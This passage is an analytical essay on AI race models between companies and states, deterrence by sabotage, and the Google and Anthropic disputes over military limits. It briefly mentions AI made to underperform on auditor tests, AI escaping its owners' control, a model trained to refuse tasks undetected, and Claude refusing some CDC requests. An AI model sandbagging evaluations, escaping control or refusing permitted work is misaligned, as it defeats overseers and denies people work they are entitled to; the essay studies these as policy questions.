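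For four agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, the agencies will choose about 41 percent more training than would maximize the industry's profits.

In both Gan's and Tsoy's models, a company gains by taking business from its rivals. Companies do this by arriving sooner in Gan's model and by being safer in Tsoy's, so competition can raise or lower safety depending on what wins customers. But more competitors do not always mean more safety in Tsoy's model, because as the number of agencies grows, each one makes less profit and would pay for less safety by itself.

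The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has equal bargaining power with the agencies and charges a flat subscription, so it receives half of the benefit. If the value of its training to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount of training, it will do about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The provider in this supply chain is the frontier company, so incentives for safety work are weakest where the danger is greatest in the other models.

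Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves existing legal liability from the agencies to the provider, nobody changes how much they invest, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. Additional liability does increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. A minimum safety standard can also increase it, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

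Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not contradict the race models. It also depends on the firm losing something when an accident happens. A bank whose AI wrongly rejects a loan applicant may lose nothing if the applicant never learns why. Competition then gives the bank little reason to prevent the error, which is a practical argument for Leo's demand that people be able to trace responsibility for a decision.

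### What someone would have to measure

To find out which of Fudenberg and Koh's regions the industry is in, researchers would need to know how much a company's profits depend on its own progress and on its rivals'. Sales records could help by showing, for instance, how many customers a company loses when a competitor releases a better model. Researchers would also need to know how long companies keep new capabilities hidden. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as employees, so they could test internal models and check how a company divides its compute, but it warns that companies might make their AI underperform on those tests.

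The speed of safety progress is harder to measure because it has to be on the same scale as capability, and no such scale exists. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, so it would require companies to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then be paying for research that helped its competitors just as much.

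The hazard is the hardest to estimate, since nobody can estimate it from past catastrophes. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging the judgments of several independent assessors, but expects companies to pressure the assessors. Even a good estimate might not be enough, because real companies act on what they believe the hazard to be, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know it.

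The models include harm to people only when it costs a company money, so none of these measurements would show how much harm a race does to people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters because it ends profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted society's losses. Gan's common rule is best for the companies but not for the public, whose losses it leaves out. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers, measured in money.

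Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does put a value on lives. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A company worth $5 trillion that considered only its own losses would count less than 0.2 percent of what was at stake, even before including anyone outside the United States. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most scenarios, even without giving any weight to future generations.

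Counting lives in this way would make companies more cautious in all the race models. It would still give each life a price, which Kant's idea of dignity rules out. It would also do nothing for people harmed by AI that works as its owner intends. For example, if a company sold a government a system for tracking dissidents, these models would include the revenue but not the harm to the dissidents.

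## Models of a race between states to superintelligence

Most work on races between states to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, meaning that its military could defeat every other. This work starts from the fear that a state that lost the race could lose its independence, and not just profits as a company would.

### Whether the first state would gain a decisive advantage

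*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to rise very quickly, because during a slow rise other states could build their own systems or attack the leading project. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy.

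Amodei makes the best argument for rapid progress, which is that each generation of AI will help build the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think fully automated research could make even a lead of a few months overwhelming. The leader could then develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects slower and more uneven progress because scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the weapons, which could take years.

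The condition about nuclear weapons looks harder to meet. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. The attacker would also need near-perfect results, because a country with 600 warheads would still have six after a strike that destroyed 99 percent of them.

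Even if no state could gain a decisive advantage, leaders might believe that one could. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise say an all-out race would stem from expecting a huge and lasting first-mover advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which states accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A government that took this view would have much less reason to hurry.

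### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, know what is at stake and value survival above all. They argue that these assumptions, which are meant to justify a race, imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

One danger is war. If a US project threatened to cancel out China's nuclear weapons, China might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for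 safety. This last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful, because the same lead would give its rival a motive to attack.

The premises also make a loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any military could also defeat its owner's, and the sudden rise in capability that produces a decisive advantage leaves little time to develop controls.

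The remaining danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. This would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose the democracy it was trying to protect even if it won the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds one ninth, so even a very distrustful state should hold back.

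Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States believes its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it does not build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. The United States therefore races, because the risk of disaster is 10 percent if it races and 20 percent if it holds back, even though it thinks China is 80 percent likely to hold back too.

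The danger of racing therefore does not by itself make restraint rational. In the example, restraint is rational only if the rival is less likely to race than the state's own project is to end in disaster. The 10 percent chance of disaster covers only loss of control. If the risks of war and a coup raised it to 30 percent, the United States should hold back. But a government that thought its own project was 95 percent safe would need to be 95 percent sure that its rival would not race. The example also assumes that a US project would certainly beat a Chinese one. If it might lose, racing would protect the country less.

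Inspections could supply some of the missing trust. Katzke and Futerman borrow a theory from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general does not meet these conditions but that a superintelligence project would, because it would need the largest data centres. This exception seems doubtful when commercial companies such as Alibaba present superintelligence as their goal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks, such as distinct hardware.

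### Launching before the AI is safe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding when to launch an AGI. Waiting gives safety research more time, so the chance that the AI is safe rises:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed at which that research succeeds. The state that launches first pays a cost *I*. If the AI is safe, it produces a prize *V*, and the second state receives a share *S*. If the AI is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

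launching first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it makes no difference when a state compares them. A state would rather launch first than come second if

*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π).

But launching is better than nothing only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls the range of prizes between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each state launches for fear of coming second, although it expects to lose by launching.

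Suppose a launch costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, each state loses 100 if it is not, and the winner takes the whole prize. Launching first is then better than coming second if the prize exceeds 20, but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 120. With a prize of 60, launching first yields 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and coming second yields −50. Each state launches, although both would be better off if neither did. If each state stood to lose 1,000 instead, the lower threshold would still be 20 but the upper one would rise to 1,020. A worse catastrophe would not deter the states, and it would widen the range of prizes for which they launch at an expected loss.

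Both states would benefit from waiting longer. If five years of safety research gave a 50 percent chance of safety, another five years would raise it to 75 percent. A state that launched for a prize of 60 would then gain 10 instead of losing 30.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance, it would launch even if the prize for winning were close to nothing, just to keep the rival from launching first.

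These results depend on the assumption that if one state waits, the other launches. Suppose the rival might also wait, and that two waiting states get 0 each. With a prize of 60, waiting is better once the rival is more than 40 percent likely to wait. If the payoff from ruin is −1,000, a 4 percent chance that the rival waits is enough. A worse catastrophe therefore does discourage a launch, as long as neither state treats the other's launch as certain. Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself also relies on each state being certain that the other will launch.

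Tan proposes making the first state bear more of the loss from an unsafe launch, or giving the second state more of the prize. In the example, launching would benefit the two states together only if the prize exceeded 220. The first state would wait for a prize that large before launching if it stood to lose an additional 200 from an unsafe AI, or if the second state were sure of about 45 percent of the prize. Tan suggests that developers pay a deposit, but grants that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin. More basically, no authority can force a superpower to pay. Sharing the prize depends on the goodwill of a winner that, by assumption, dominates everyone else.

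### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. The winner's AI is certain to be safe if the winner paused and has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced. The model has three outcomes:

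- a safe win, worth 1;
- a safe loss, worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1;
- a catastrophe, which costs both states *C*.

Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses. A number σ measures how much luck affects the result. With *s* as the 85 percent chance that a racing winner's AI is safe, and *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, a state should pause if

rival pauses: *C* ≥ *r* × *W* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

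rival races: *C* ≥ *r* × *sW* × (e^*B* − 1) ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

where *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For evenly matched states, *r* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, more luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2)** | *C* ≥ 0.76 | *C* ≥ 2.16 |
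| **Winner takes all, less luck (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1)** | *C* ≥ 1.59 | *C* ≥ 8.86 |
| **Smaller advantage, less luck (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1)** | *C* ≥ 0.81 | *C* ≥ 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 0.76, face a trust dilemma if it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and pause whatever the other does if it is above 2.16. A state should therefore pause alone if a catastrophe would be just over twice as bad as a safe win is good. Human extinction would surely meet that threshold, so a government that believed in the danger should pause alone. No government has done so, which suggests either that governments do not believe in the danger or that the model understates the disadvantages of pausing.

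The model makes the loss from pausing look small, because a state that pauses keeps developing superintelligence with maximum safety and, in the top row, still beats a racing rival 32 percent of the time. If a paused state could not win, the 15 percent risk from a racing rival would be the same whether or not the state joined the race, and joining would be better by 0.425 however large *C* was. Tan describes the same cancellation. The two models' results differ mainly because only this one gives a cautious state a chance of winning.

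An agreement by both states to stop completely would be more fragile. If the status quo were worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that raced alone were sure to win, each state would be better off stopping once *C* reached about 2.3, but only as long as its rival also stopped.

When one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose, with the values in the top row, that the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. It pauses even against a racing rival once *C* reaches 0.70. The state behind keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches 1.57, because racing is its best chance to overtake. An agreement therefore depends more on convincing the state behind to pause.

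Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments have since founded. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state cannot stop its rival by force in any of these models. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy in which it can. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to disable any rival project that comes close to dominance. It might begin with covert sabotage of a training run,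 move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to seize dominance.

Many critics doubt that a state would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that victims might struggle to identify the attacker. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are hard to hide, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also argue that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. But MIRI finds the appeal to inspections circular, because a state needs to know what its rival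 is doing before it can make a well-aimed threat.

Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about where to draw the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully automated AI research, which most forecasts place months or years before superintelligence. MIRI considers this too late, and points out that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. It would draw earlier lines around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down its power grid. But that threat concerns visible damage, whereas automated research inside a company could go unnoticed.

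Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that developers can restore a copy of a model saved before an attack, and that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence would still be useful if it slowed a rival, made it spend money on protection and discouraged it from using the riskiest methods.

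The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side might attack because of a mistaken report. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would make this less dangerous. The doctrine probably doesn't create the temptation, but a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to back down when the evidence is unclear.

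Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide and disperse those projects to make them harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some of these protections, because a rival could see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. The disagreement reflects a security dilemma, since the same defences can protect a peaceful project or an aggressive one. Mazarr's plan makes more sense if AI improves gradually. If one state could suddenly gain dominance, its rivals might regret having let it hide its data centres.

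### How the approaches compare

| | Players | What they know | What counts as losing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | The United States and China | What superintelligence would mean, but not whether the rival will hold back | Foreign domination, war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home | An agreement not to build it, with inspections |
| Tan | Two identical states | The prize and the risks, and that the rival will launch | Coming second or global ruin | Deposits against unsafe launches, and a shared prize |
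| Roussel and colleagues | Two states, possibly unequal | Who is ahead and how bad a catastrophe would be, but not who will win | The rival's supremacy or a catastrophe | A moratorium by both states |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Several powerful states | Whatever spies and inspectors can find out | A rival's dominance or an AI nobody controls | Threats of sabotage that lead to inspections |

Katzke and Futerman make much the same prediction as the supporters of deterrence, that states will attack a project that threatens them. They treat this as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support deterrence, want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Their plan requires any attacks to stay limited, which Katzke and Futerman doubt would happen.

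All four models treat each state as a single player most of the time. In the moratorium model, a safe win is worth 1 to a state whether its citizens stay free or a small group seizes power. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments also have to win elections, which can conflict with the country's long-term interests. Tan adds up the losses of only two states. For the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, this sum would leave out most of the victims of a global catastrophe.

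Citizens could reasonably want a pause sooner than their government does. If a safe win has a 50% chance of ending in a coup that leaves citizens as badly off as foreign domination would, it is worth half as much to them. For the evenly matched states in the top row of the moratorium table, both thresholds would then halve, from 0.76 to 0.38 and from 2.16 to 1.08. A leader who expected to keep power after the coup would still use the original thresholds.

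Katzke and Futerman come closest to including citizens, because they count the loss of democracy as a defeat. They add that a country would have to develop superintelligence quickly and secretly to win a race, so the public would have no say in it. But their trust dilemma exists only if leaders see concentrated power as a danger, and some leaders would want that power.

Deterrence by sabotage could also harm people outside the race. MIRI suggests that threats against AI projects alone may be too weak, so a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. If those targets included a city's power supply, the state would be using the city's residents as a means to pressure their government. Under Kant's rule, that would be wrong even if the threat worked.

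## Company limits on weapons and surveillance at Google and Anthropic

The arms-race models leave out the people an AI system harms when it works as its owner intends. Google and Anthropic have both turned down military work to protect such people. Google later dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition. Anthropic kept two of its limits, and the US government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

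### Project Maven and Google's list

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search drone footage for people, vehicles and buildings, because its analysts could not watch all the video. Google supplied some of the software under a contract that few of its employees knew about until Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees doubted that its use would stay non-offensive, since the military could use the same images to choose targets. Over 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

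In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Within a week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, including a list of four things the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
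- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google promised less in the list than its employees had asked for. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and that the list might change. Google alone judged whether a project complied. Because the weapons clause depended on a technology's main purpose, Google could have argued that the clause did not cover general image recognition, even if the military used it to find targets.

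It is hard to tell how much business Google lost because of the list. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Four years later, with the list still in force, Google was one of four companies that won shares of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion in total.

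Maven continued without Google, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of the project, and a year later it raised the contract's limit to almost $1.3 billion. Google's contract had been worth about $9 million, although internal emails showed that managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

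OpenAI changed its rules before Google did. In January 2024 The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It did not attribute the change to a rival. In December 2024 it agreed to help the weapons company Anduril improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

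Google removed its list of forbidden AI uses on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also argued that companies and governments that share these values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but as standards that "appropriate" oversight should align with. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether oversight is appropriate than to check Google's products against a list of forbidden uses.

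The post named no rival, and no contract that Google had lost because of the list. Its argument also does not explain why Google had to drop its promise about surveillance. The belief that democracies should lead in AI might justify building weapons for them, but a democracy can lead without violating international norms on spying.

Competition probably contributed to the change, but other events may have too. In November 2024 Meta had opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and Anthropic had agreed to supply Claude to them through Palantir, so Google's competitors were already supplying customers it wanted. President Trump had taken office two weeks before the announcement, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that alarmed American investors. Competition with China, competition with OpenAI for Pentagon contracts and the new government would each explain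 the timing about equally well.

Google's staff had also lost much of their influence. In 2018 the company gave in to a letter from employees, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. If staff pressure had kept Google to its promise, there was little left to do so by 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

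### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for these customers to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

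Anthropic could enforce these exceptions only through the contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this a general policy in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to give up the two exceptions.

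Amodei defended them on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His main concern was that the law lets government agencies buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. This is an objection of principle, and it gets stronger as models improve.

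His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that present AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved. He offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable, and said the weapons also needed guardrails that do not yet exist. So Anthropic might drop this exception once models and oversight improve. Pope Francis's objection would have applied however accurate the weapons became. States are still negotiating rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

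Anthropic partly mixed the two kinds of objection in its private talks with the Pentagon. It argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is also a concern about reliability.

Anthropic's surveillance exception protected only Americans, and Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Human dignity belongs equally to everyone, so it cannot by itself justify protecting only Americans. A better justification is that a government has more power over its own citizens, and that spying on voters threatens the elections that hold it to account. Google's old surveillance clause covered people of every nationality but was much vaguer.

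### The refusal and the punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

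Amodei refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February, the same week that Anthropic weakened a separate promise about pausing development. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read the letter as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

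OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, as Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. News reports that week said Elon Musk's company xAI had also accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the terms it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. If Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with AI, such terms protect people less than an independent ban would. After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans. Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, and he later apologised for its tone.

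### The government's case

If a supplier decides which lawful operations the military may carry out, it takes over a decision that belongs to accountable officials. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A military with several suppliers might also have to check several sets of rules before acting in an emergency.

Anthropic replied that it only set general terms and left operational decisions to the military. But Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have good reason to object to calling a supplier for permission.

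The government also argued that a supplier with this much control is itself a security risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. AI adds to the problem because nobody can predict everything a model will do by inspecting it. A company could train a future version to refuse tasks the company disapproved of, and tests might miss the change. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked to fix the problem and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

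Both sides therefore relied on the fact that AI is unpredictable. Amodei thought this made Claude unfit to choose targets, while the government thought it made Claude too risky to accept from a company it distrusted.

These arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else but poor reasons for a boycott, because a defence contractor that used Claude to answer emails in its civilian business would not endanger any weapon. It is also unclear how much the two exceptions would have limited the Pentagon in practice. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude, although a government may reasonably want to keep an option it does not expect to use.

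### Two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the broader case, which covered Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. On 26 March she blocked the measures while the case continued. According to Tillman's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, she wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish" the company.

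On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

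Much of her evidence came from the government's conduct. Its whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. In court it stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

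Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that the agency may choose any AI vendor it likes. The order protects a company from punishment for publicly defending its limits, but the company can still lose the contract if it keeps them.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the narrower case, brought under a 2018 procurement security law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg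 Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, so it disagreed with Lin on the Constitution as well as on the wording of two laws.

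The two courts also gave different causes for the designation. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), attributed it to the company's refusal. If refusing a contract term can lawfully lead to designation, any supplier with limits of its own is at risk, even one that makes no public statements. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

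The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the latest rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain but go against the government-wide ban and the boycott. Congress may also intervene. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in July contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

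### Whether rivals undid the refusals

The five questions have quite different answers for the two companies.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **What did it promise?** | No weapons and no surveillance that violates international norms, in a list that could change | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, as contract terms |
| **Which rival did anyone point to?** | None by name, only "global competition" | Hegseth pointed to "many other vendors" |
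| **What changed?** | Google removed the list | Anthropic kept its exceptions and lost its Pentagon work |
| **Was competition the cause?** | Probably one of several | It made Anthropic replaceable, but the demand came from the Pentagon |
| **What held the promise in place?** | Mostly the staff, while they had influence | The company's leaders, while a court limited the punishment |

A refusal keeps a capability from a customer only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Suppose three rivals could do the work and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is only 12.5 percent. Each would have to be about 79 percent likely to refuse for that chance to reach 50 percent. A government that punishes refusal makes it even less likely that all three will refuse.

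On this measure, Google's refusal achieved little. Palantir and others continued Maven, and the programme grew far beyond the contract Google gave up. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic even faster, with an agreement announced within hours. But it kept negotiating for access to Claude after the designation, so its other suppliers were presumably not perfect substitutes. Nobody outside the government knows whether it has used any company's AI for the two disputed purposes, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic's refusal has directly protected anyone from them.

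The refusal did have indirect effects. It drew public attention to the surveillance that American law already allows, and the resulting criticism led OpenAI to change its wording. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Catholic theologians and former military leaders also filed briefs supporting the company.

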